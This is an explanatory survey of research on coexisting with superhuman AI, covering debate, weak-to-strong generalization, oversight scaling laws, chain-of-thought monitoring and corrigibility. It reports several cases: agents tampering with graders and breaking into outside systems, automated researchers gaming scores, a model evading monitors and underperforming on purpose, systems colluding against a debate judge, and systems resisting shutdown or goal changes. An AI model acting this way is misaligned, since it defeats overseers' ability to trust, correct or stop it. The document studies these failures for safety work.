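# Research on Coexisting with AI Systems More Capable than Humans

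## What it means to coexist with a more capable system

In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told Britain's Channel 4 News that people put far too little effort into "figuring out how we can share the planet with a super-intelligent AI" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). In April Hinton had told a conference in Geneva that nobody yet knows whether people can coexist with such a system, and guessed that perhaps one per cent of work on AI goes into making it safe (AFP report in Malay Mail, 2026). It troubled him that he knew of very few cases in which far more intelligent things leave far less intelligent ones free.

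Work on AI falls broadly into capability work, which uses research, computing and engineering to make AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which aims to prevent harm from them. Coexistence research overlaps with safety research and adds the study of institutions and of the roles left for people. Hinton's November remark is in effect a claim about neglectedness, which is how little effort a problem receives relative to its importance. Researchers use neglectedness to estimate what an extra unit of effort would achieve. Hinton's April remark complicates his claim, because if coexistence turned out to be impossible, more effort would mostly just show that it is, which would be useful if it happened before anyone built the system. Assessing either remark requires defining what counts as coexistence and whom the system is more capable than.

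### More capable than whom, and at what

An overseer is the person or body responsible for judging, permitting or stopping what an AI system does. A system is more capable than its overseers when it reliably outperforms them at the tasks they are supposed to oversee. This depends on the overseer and the tasks as well as the system, so the same system can be more capable than the junior engineer who approves its code and less capable than the engineer who designed the program. The gap may be confined to one field or general. Superintelligence is the extreme form of the general gap, an AI system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Some definitions are stricter. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires the system to surpass large organisations of people, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced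 AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) says the term usually means intelligence beyond the sum of all human intelligence.

"More capable" can mean several things, and a system may be more capable in one sense but not another. It can mean better performance on a single task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists chess, Go, shogi and protein structure prediction as tasks on which AI systems have convincingly outperformed people, often by methods quite unlike human ones. Better performance across most work is a much stronger condition. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and AI, calls a system "supercompetent" only if it outperforms every human in every productive domain.

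Speed and number matter separately from quality. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. Even if each agent were no better than a good mathematician, a human supervisor would see only a small fraction of their work. More copies do not automatically produce proportionally more output, though. *Organizing Intelligence* uses a second term, "supercooperative", for systems whose output per copy grows without limit as an all-AI firm expands, and a supercompetent system may lack this property.

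A system's power to act is distinct from its capability and depends on its permissions, tools, money and the people willing to carry out its advice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that high capability should be kept separate from high autonomy. An operator can let a very capable system analyse and recommend while someone else holds the authority to execute. The paper adds that this arrangement protects only against unsupervised action, because a person with bad intentions can do great harm with a system that has little autonomy.

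A chess engine can have one of these advantages to an extreme degree without having the others. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) bets that AlphaZero, the program DeepMind introduced in 2017, would win a hundred games before all the world's grandmasters, conferring over one move a day, won a single one. AlphaZero is therefore a far more capable system by the definition above, but this has no effect on anyone's freedom. It can't act on anything beyond the board, and its overseers can use the rules of chess to tell who won without understanding its moves.

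A calculator is faster and more accurate than its user, but the user could do every step by hand, given time, and would recognise each as correct. The user can therefore still judge the answer, which is a better reason for leaving calculators out of this discussion than their label in "Levels of AGI", a scale by Morris and colleagues. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale, which, among narrow systems, puts calculator software at level 0, "no AI", and the chess engine Stockfish at level 5, superhuman.

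The large company is a harder case. It outperforms every person in it and most of those who supervise it, and no director could do all the work the board approves. It also has legal standing: Fourie treats the corporation as the paradigm of a non-human agent in law, which owns property, makes contracts and sues in its own name. A company is not an AI system and so falls outside the definition, but it may be the closest thing to the precedent Hinton was missing, since people have kept a good deal of freedom alongside companies. However, the philosopher Velasquez, whose objection Fourie recounts, held that a corporation's acts always originate in its members. Members can refuse an order, resign or testify. The analogy is weaker for an AI system doing the same work, because it would lack those checks unless someone built substitutes.

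A system may prove theorems in ways its users cannot follow. If it writes a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks each step, the users can know that the proof is valid without understanding why. They still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. The system is better than its users at producing proofs, but they can still reliably judge most of its work. Oversight is seriously difficult only when a system outperforms its overseers at a task and they also lack a test they can trust.

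### Where current systems stand

By late 2026, the gap between AI systems and humans was plain in parts of mathematics and software. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many of them formalised in Lean. They also mention the translation of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is more than 35,000 lines a day, too many for one reviewer to read carefully. Another system found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could let a local user gain higher privileges, and drafted fixes for them.

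The list shows AI systems at their best. Several items rest on the developers' own reports, some results are only candidates, and the most impressive runs were expensive. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (February 2026) described models as "jagged", meaning good at reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge but poor at long-term memory storage and speed. The judgment on speed already looks dated after the Bun transfer. Performance is still uneven, though, and Sienicki and Sienicki warned in October that success in one setting does not establish reliability in another. Lo and Zhao note that people also retain considerable influence over which systems get deployed, funded and copied.

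Oversight can fail before systems are better than humans at everything. Lo and Zhao recount a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their activity trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could do this without superintelligence because they had enough skill in one field, there were many copies of them, and they had a way to reach systems outside the evaluation.

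### Coexistence and the aims it resembles

Coexistence is a lasting arrangement in which people keep their lives, their freedom and a say over their future alongside more capable systems. Alignment means making a system's aims match what its designers or society intend. Because coexistence describes the society rather than the system, it can fail even when the system has no faults.

Control is people's ability to direct, limit, correct or stop a system, whatever its aims. A related idea, corrigibility, is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. Another, scalable oversight, covers methods that let weaker overseers judge the work of stronger systems, usually with help from other AI systems. Control helps people coexist with more capable systems, but how much it benefits people at large depends on who holds it.

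Containment is narrower because it only limits what a system can reach, such as networks, tools or the people it might persuade. The term is now used in politics too. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global AI containment body. Containment might give people time to work out how to coexist with these systems, but it cannot be all that coexistence involves, because most of what people want from the systems requires using their work in the outside world.

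Survival is the least demanding aim, and even alignment does not guarantee it. Lo and Zhao show this in a model where AI lineages compete to replicate. Each copy either performs a service for people, at some cost to its own replication, or spends everything on replicating. People help failed systems recover and can favour those that served them, and natural selection then determines what share of AI activity is aligned. A separate calculation gives the share that people need in order to survive as AI systems become ever more numerous. Call the benefit of aligned activity to human population growth *b*, the harm from self-directed activity *h*, the growth people would manage on their own *g*, and the greatest influence AI activity can come to have on human growth *E*. The required share is

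*f* = (*h* − *g*/*E*) / (*b* + *h*).

If benefit and harm are equal and AI influence has no ceiling, *g*/*E* goes to zero and half of all AI activity must serve people. Selection can favour a share above zero but below half. If it does, and AI systems can outgrow people without human help, some alignment persists while the human population falls to zero. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions and different random failures, humans ended up on the safe side within ten generations in 52 per cent of runs.

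That percentage follows from chosen parameters and is not a forecast. The useful result is that having some alignment does not logically imply having enough. Survival would not be enough for coexistence either, because Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe in its own right, which could happen while people remain alive and even prosperous.

### Three test cases

Three imagined societies separate the aims more sharply than definitions do.

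| Case | Alignment | Control | A say for people at large |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obedient system serves a tyrant | With the tyrant's aims | The tyrant has it | None |
| A kind system decides everything for people | With people's welfare | Nobody has it | None |
| Safe systems work in a society that no longer needs people | With their owners' aims | Owners have it, system by system | Fades over time |

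A tyrant's AI system may be perfectly corrigible, stopping when told, accepting every correction and never deceiving the person in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki treat misuse as a separate route to disaster because harm can begin with a system that works exactly as intended. The fault lies with tyranny, which is much older than AI, but earlier tyrants depended on soldiers, clerks and taxpayers who could refuse. A system able to do their work removes much of that dependence.

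With the kind system, people are healthy, safe and perhaps happier than they are now. TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* discusses Hinton's proposal that AI should have something like maternal instincts towards people, which raises the question of how close to this case one would be willing to live. Some people would accept it gladly, and people disagree about whether governing oneself has value beyond its results. Either way, there is a reason to object. A patient who leaves the decisions to a surgeon can change surgeons, but people who cannot replace the kind system have no remedy if its aims drift or if they misjudged its kindness at the start.

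In the third society, firms and governments find that they can do without human work, and then without human consent, and they attend less and less to what people want, even though no system disobeys or causes an accident. This is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions stop depending on people. Inspecting the systems one at a time would not reveal it. Delegation alone is not disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, because people may keep the right to revise the arrangement and the practical means of doing so. Whether they can still realistically reverse it depends on mundane things such as retained expertise, independent infrastructure and an available replacement.

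### An arrangement or a partnership

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki published a definition of coexistence as a lasting arrangement in which what AI systems do stays open to effective correction, restriction and replacement. They add that one can use the word without regarding AI systems as persons or assuming that they have interests.

The formula alone would accept the tyrant's arrangement, since he can correct, restrict and replace his system whenever he likes. To exclude this case, the paper also requires "meaningful human agency" and asks anyone who applies the idea to specify whose interests count. The paper acknowledges that it supplies no scale for measuring how stable an arrangement is, so its condition for acceptable coexistence cannot be tested until someone chooses indicators. Plausible ones are available, such as whether supervisors still have working ways to intervene,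 or whether an institution could actually replace a system it relies on.

Other accounts also consider what coexistence should offer the AI systems. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) rejects obedience as the model and proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI systems develop together on reciprocal terms. This account also values reversibility, but it adds the "developmental freedom" of the AI systems, within bounds. In the paper's simulations, too little governance can lead to domination, and too much can suppress that freedom, which counts as a failure. A society that kept its AI systems under tight control permanently while its people flourished would therefore pass the October test but fall short on Chakraborty's. The simulations cannot settle which definition is right, because they assume that developmental freedom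 is valuable.

Hinton leans towards the second camp, at least on the underlying question. In the abstract of his MIT CSAIL talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, he discusses the idea that AI systems cannot have subjective experience or genuine desires, claims that most people have a wrong theory of what subjective experience is, and promises a way to reframe the problem of coexistence. If AI systems do have desires, an account of coexistence that ignores their interests is incomplete.

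Reciprocity, however, does not require an answer to that question. In Lo and Zhao's model, people reward the systems that serve them, and those systems replicate more than others. The model does not assume that any system wants anything or reasons about human welfare. Fourie similarly separates legal from moral agency, so that courts could consider whether an AI system's acts have legal consequences without first deciding whether it is a moral agent. Much of what the partnership accounts recommend in practice could therefore go ahead on the thinner definition, which people can also check now.

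The problem with the thinner definition is the word "replacement". If some systems do have interests, replacing one may wrong it, and a system with plans of its own would have a reason to avoid being replaced. An arrangement could then satisfy the October definition and still be unjust and unstable.

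## Judging work that people cannot check themselves

People can correct, restrict or replace an AI system in time only if they can tell when its work has gone wrong. Developers also rely on this ability during training. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. This method rewards whatever people approve of, which comes close to rewarding good work when they can tell good work from bad. If they can't, an answer that looks right scores as well as one that is right, and training will favour convincing answers where they are easier to produce than correct ones.

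### When checking is easier than doing

Anyone can quickly check a finished sudoku by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, no matter how hard the puzzle was to solve. A formal proof is also easy to check, even when it was hard to find.

A finance minister who receives a ten-year economic plan from an AI system cannot test whether it is better than the alternatives. The plan's effects will arrive over a decade, mixed up with those of elections, wars and harvests, and nobody will see how another plan would have done. The minister can check the arithmetic and consult economists, but if the system is better at economics than they are, their opinion is least useful where the plan departs from what they would have advised.

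*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether people can demonstrate them or judge the results. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and a model can learn these by imitation. They can't demonstrate others, such as making a robot do a backflip, but they can recognise when the result is good. In the hardest tasks, a person can't recognise a good answer even with an explanation, because a flaw may be too subtle to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be mistaken, in which case the judge needs a criticism of the criticism, and so on. The paper proposes debate, a method that turns this series of criticisms into a contest.

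### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave more true, useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and training rewards each system for winning. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

Suppose two debaters are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. Bali is warmer, but the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument rather than a full comparison of the two places, and each debater has good reason to choose their strongest point. The debate ends when one debater has nothing left to add that could change the judge's mind. According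 to Irving and colleagues, this produces honest answers only if it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where this holds.

"AI safety via debate" gives a theoretical account of how much a debate between two AI systems could extend what a weak judge can decide. It models the human judge as an algorithm *J* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone on a question *q*, *J* can settle the problems in the class P. If a system may give *J* some evidence *x* to check, the answer is yes whenever there is an *x* that makes *J*(*q*, *x*) true. This gives the class NP, which covers puzzles like sudoku. If an opponent may then reply with any *y*, the first debater wins only if there is an *x* such that *J*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true for every *y*. Each further turn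 adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's length and both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, and most theorists believe it is far larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

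Irving and colleagues illustrate the mechanism by counting prime numbers, but adding up invoices is a simpler example. Alice, an AI system, reports the total of 1,024 invoices, a claim that rests on 1,024 sub-claims, one for each amount. Bob, a second system, says the total is wrong. Alice must then give a total for each half of the pile. If the two totals do not add up to her original figure, the judge sees the error at once. If they do add up and the original figure was false, at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, and they continue until one invoice is left. After ten halvings, the judge has done ten additions and checks one invoice. If only one entry were false, a judge who checked one invoice at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. A million invoices would take only twenty halvings. If Alice is honest, all her subtotals are true,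 and whichever halves Bob picks, the last invoice will match her figure.

The theorem assumes much more than a real debate can offer. Both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and the judge never errs on the small question at the end. The evidence must also be genuine, and nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. Their one experiment used an image classifier as the judge, which had to name a handwritten digit from a few pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. This is good evidence that debate can help a weak judge when the debaters cannot forge what they show, but it is little evidence about whether the same holds for people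 arguing about economic policy.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Bob could easily check the invoices by adding them up himself. A dishonest Alice would do better to break her false claim into pieces that are each very hard to assess. Bob may know that the conclusion is false, and so that at least one piece is false, but lack the computing power to find out which. The rules still require him to pick one, so he guesses, probably wrongly, and the judge sides with Alice.

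This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take it seriously partly because it arose on its own in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020. An earlier answer, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), removed the repeated splitting. A debater with limited computing power can then win by arguing for the correct answer, but it has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. Much of debate's appeal was that it made this unnecessary. For a large program, writing out the whole argument means documenting how and why every part works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

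In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into sub-claims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. If neither of them can locate a mistake, Bob wins. A tangled argument therefore works against Alice, because she cannot show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable if she cannot assess the sub-claims either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

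The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments by doubting many steps a little. Suppose a claim holds only if all 1,024 of its independent sub-claims hold. If each is 99.99 per cent likely, the claim is about 90 per cent likely. If each is 99.9 per cent likely, a difference that few human judges could defend, the claim drops to 36 per cent. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims have no large effect on the conclusion. Software with many overlapping tests can meet this condition, since no single test matters much. An economic plan that works only if forty linked assumptions all come true probably can't, even if it is right.

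Without stability the protocol still rejects false arguments on average, so it tends to err by rejecting good work. That is the better error for an overseer, although a government using the protocol might see a less careful rival act on advice the government had rejected. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake, but these specialists had at first missed it in a few pages of mathematics, which is unusually easy to check.

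### Weak teachers and strong students

Instead of giving the judge more help, developers could hope that a strong system will make good use of poor supervision. Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 under the name weak-to-strong generalization. Nobody had a superhuman system to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the more capable system. The small model learns a task and labels new examples, with many mistakes, and the large model trains on those labels. The large model may learn to copy the mistakes. But if it already has some grasp of the task from earlier training, the labels may be enough to indicate the intended task, and it may then do the task better than the small model can.

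To score the outcome, researchers also train the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling, and compute

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher).

If the teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right, the student gets 72 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.6. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the bad labels did no harm. Calculating the score requires the correct answers, which overseers will not have in the cases that worry them most. Researchers can use the score to develop a method on tasks with known answers, but they can only hope the method will also work where the answers are unknown.

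Later work produced much higher scores but also showed that a high score may mean little. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a project that Anthropic announced in April in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The researchers first spent seven days hand-tuning four known methods for predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

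The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly practising on the test set. Some exploited this in ways the researchers had not foreseen, such as training the same model from many random starting points and keeping whichever happened to score best, or changing one answer at a time and watching the score to work out the correct labels. On a related coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which bypassed the weak teacher that the experiment was meant to study. Wen and colleagues therefore also tried two of the discovered methods on new tasks. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding, the other only on mathematics. When they applied one of the leading methods to a much larger model on Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the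 larger model knew. They may be right, but so far the gains have been shown only in small models on tasks with known answers.

### How success falls as the gap grows

None of this says how wide a gap oversight can survive. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure it with games between language models. One side, the Guard, stands for the overseer. The other, the Houdini, tries to get past it. They let many models play both roles and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A Guard with rating *G* beats a Houdini with rating *H* with probability

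*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A Guard wins half its games against an equal opponent, 24 per cent when it trails by 200 points, 9 per cent when it trails by 400, and 1 per cent when it trails by 800.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, the researchers used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and tested how well it predicts skill at overseeing or escaping oversight. In their model, skill is flat for systems too weak to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, then is flat again once better play is no longer possible. A simple counting game showed this pattern. In the four games meant to resemble oversight, the relationship between general ability and skill varied a good deal. More capable debate judges did better while more capable debaters gained almost nothing, which is encouraging.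 In a game about malicious code, general ability helped the attacker more than the defender, although stronger attackers improved mostly by writing hidden flaws that worked more often, and those flaws were no harder to spot.

A Guard can oversee a system slightly stronger than itself, and if that goes well, people can trust that system to oversee a third, and so on up to the strongest. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In an evenly balanced game, extra steps lower that chance. Two steps of 200 points succeed about 6 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for a single step of 400. Extra steps can help when the game favours the Guard. Suppose that a Guard outrates an equally capable Houdini by 400 points, that each point of general ability adds one point of skill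 in either role, and that the system to be overseen is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. By the paper's formulas, one step then succeeds 9 per cent of the time, two steps 25 per cent, four steps 33 per cent and eight steps 27 per cent.

For each of their four games, the researchers used the fitted lines to predict success with the best number of steps.

| Game | The Guard's task | Predicted success at a general gap of 400 points |
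|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional AI system from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate judge learns almost nothing from the debaters. Debate has a far higher success rate than the other three games because a judge who guesses would be right 50 per cent of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the others. Success rates fall further as the gap widens, with debate levelling off at about 50 per cent.

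The direction of these results is more reliable than the percentages. The Houdinis were prompted to deceive, another language model judged the wargame's imaginary escapes, and the models date from early 2025 or before. But coexistence has to last, so repeated risks matter, and the paper's arithmetic on them applies whatever the true rates are. If overseeing each new generation of systems carries a 10 per cent chance of permanent failure, and a new generation arrives every year, the chance of still having control falls below half within seven years.

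### AI systems as safety researchers

Agents like those that worked on weak supervision could also repair other models directly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten known faults, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, wrote up a method, and then tried it by training a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the outcome on three to five safety tests and disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. One further test was kept hidden from the agents.

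The score is the percentage of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one that a method closes. The best methods closed 26 per cent of the gap for agreeing with users, 82 per cent for deception and 96 per cent for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a scoring rule instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten faults, models treated with the leading method also beat the untreated model on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

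Twenty-eight safety researchers supplied ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues rightly decline to treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is.

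One trial came closer to overseeing a stronger system. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap in automated audits, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full training. However, Opus 4.8 rates only slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general index of capability, at 158 against 156, and the audits covered only the ten faults.

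The agents could make progress because benchmarks scored their work. An agent asked to improve debate itself, or to predict how a new system will behave after a year in use, would have no comparable score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI-run research on such questions will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, and that people may combine even correct results into overconfident judgments of safety. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. The remaining mistakes may be unlike those humans make, and some of the agents' arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow.

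Adding AI reviewers helps less than it would if they were independent, because systems that share weights and training data tend to miss the same flaws. Two reviewers that each miss a tenth of all flaws would together miss a hundredth if their errors were independent, but still a tenth if they were copies of one model that overlooked the same flaws. Chen and colleagues' search for cheating shows the difficulty, because the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the same model confirmed each case. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most involved agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, though a few disguised forbidden steps from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. The count includes only cheating that the monitoring caught.

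### Reading a system's reasoning

An overseer who cannot judge an answer may still learn something from how the system reached it. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring actions and answers alone. For instance, a plan to cheat on a test may be obvious in the reasoning even when the result shows no sign of it. In separate work that predates its latest models, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told they were being monitored.

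That reassurance weakened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to write down incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text.

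OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability also fell in its standard evaluations. The lower number of flags could therefore mean that Astra misbehaves less or that it reveals less. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem six days after release, when it updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

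Honest error and deliberate deception need different remedies. *Can we safely automate alignment research* separates the difficulty of evaluating research from the possibility of scheming, in which a system hides its aims and pursues them against its overseers' wishes. Better tests make research easier to evaluate, but a scheming system may do well on every test it recognises and choose when to fail elsewhere. Two such systems might also cooperate to mislead a debate judge instead of exposing each other. Researchers also study protocols that limit the damage an untrusted model could do while people remain unsure of its aims.

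### Doing the research together

Weston and Foerster of Meta, in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025), would rather have people take part in research throughout than inspect it at the end. They argue that developers should not aim for AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement, but should train and test systems for their skill at doing research with people, from choosing the problem and designing the experiment to analysing errors and writing up the result. They call this co-improvement and claim that it would be both faster and safer than full automation.

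The argument that joint research is safer is plausible. A researcher who helped choose the question and saw the failed attempts knows which assumptions a result depends on, and can object before anyone builds on them. Someone who receives a finished paper has to reconstruct all that. However, the proposal offers no experimental evidence that joint research catches more errors. People who work daily with a persuasive and usually correct AI partner may also stop looking for its mistakes.

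The claim about speed has some evidence against it. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different broad direction helped, because agents left to themselves clustered around a few approaches, but that a fixed human workflow made results worse. In both studies, the agents worked on problems where the goal was to raise a score. Weston and Foerster have a stronger case where nobody has yet worked out what to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

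Weston and Foerster expect AI systems to outpace people in more and more respects. As that happens, the human partner contributes less and depends more on the system's explanations. Wen and colleagues say they can still understand their agents' ideas, and that verifying them takes far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the ideas to become harder to understand if developers reward only results, and suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow. A developer who did so would have to accept a lower score whenever nobody could explain the best-scoring method.

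## Designing systems that defer to people or care about them

An overseer who misses a system's mistake can still fix it later if the system accepts correction. If the system resists, the overseer has to catch every mistake before the system acts. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that remove the reason to resist. Some want a corrigible system, which accepts correction and shutdown. Others want a system that cares about people's wellbeing, so that people are safe even when they can no longer correct it. Others want a system that has no goals in the world and only answers questions, leaving any action to someone else.

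### Why a system might resist shutdown

A system may have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve while the system is running. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses Stuart Russell's phrase "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to changes to a system's goals. Suppose programmers give a system one goal, later realise that they meant another, and try to change the goal. Even if the system understands what they meant, the change would make its current goal less likely to be achieved, so it has a reason to prevent the change or to hide that one is needed.

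In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to remove an AI system's reason to resist correction, using a shutdown button as the simplest kind of correction. The system should do its job until someone presses the button, and then shut down. It should not try to stop people from pressing the button or make them press it. Any systems it builds should also shut down when someone presses the button.

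Rewarding a system for shutting down does not reliably make it leave the shutdown decision to people. Suppose it expects to produce 100 units of value by finishing its task. If the reward for shutdown is 50, it has an incentive to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If the reward is 150, it has an incentive to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until the task starts to go better or worse than expected.

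Soares and colleagues examined utility indifference, a method that keeps adjusting the reward for shutting down so that the system always expects as much from shutdown as from carrying on. Such a system shuts down on command. But it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery it builds obey the shutdown button, because the reward makes up for whatever it would lose by shutting down. It also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the system on heads and nothing on tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The system can do better by building a small arm that presses the button on tails. If the button stays unpressed, the coin must have come up heads, so carrying on is worth 10, and the reward for shutdown rises to match. A system like this would take wild gambles and shut itself down whenever one failed.

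Penalties for deceiving people have a different flaw. They leave the system looking for ways to mislead that the penalty's definition does not cover.

### Deferring to someone who knows better

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to design a system whose own goal would give it a reason to defer to people. The system tries to maximise value for a person but is unsure what that person values. If the person switches it off, it treats this as evidence that it was about to do something bad.

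In the off-switch game, the system can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person decide. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. An infallible person would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person errs one time in five, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still the best of the three options.

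If the system learns more and becomes 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting yields 8.5, while deferring to that same person yields only 7.4.

| System's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to an infallible person | Deferring to a person who errs one time in five | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 | 43% |
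| 80% | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |

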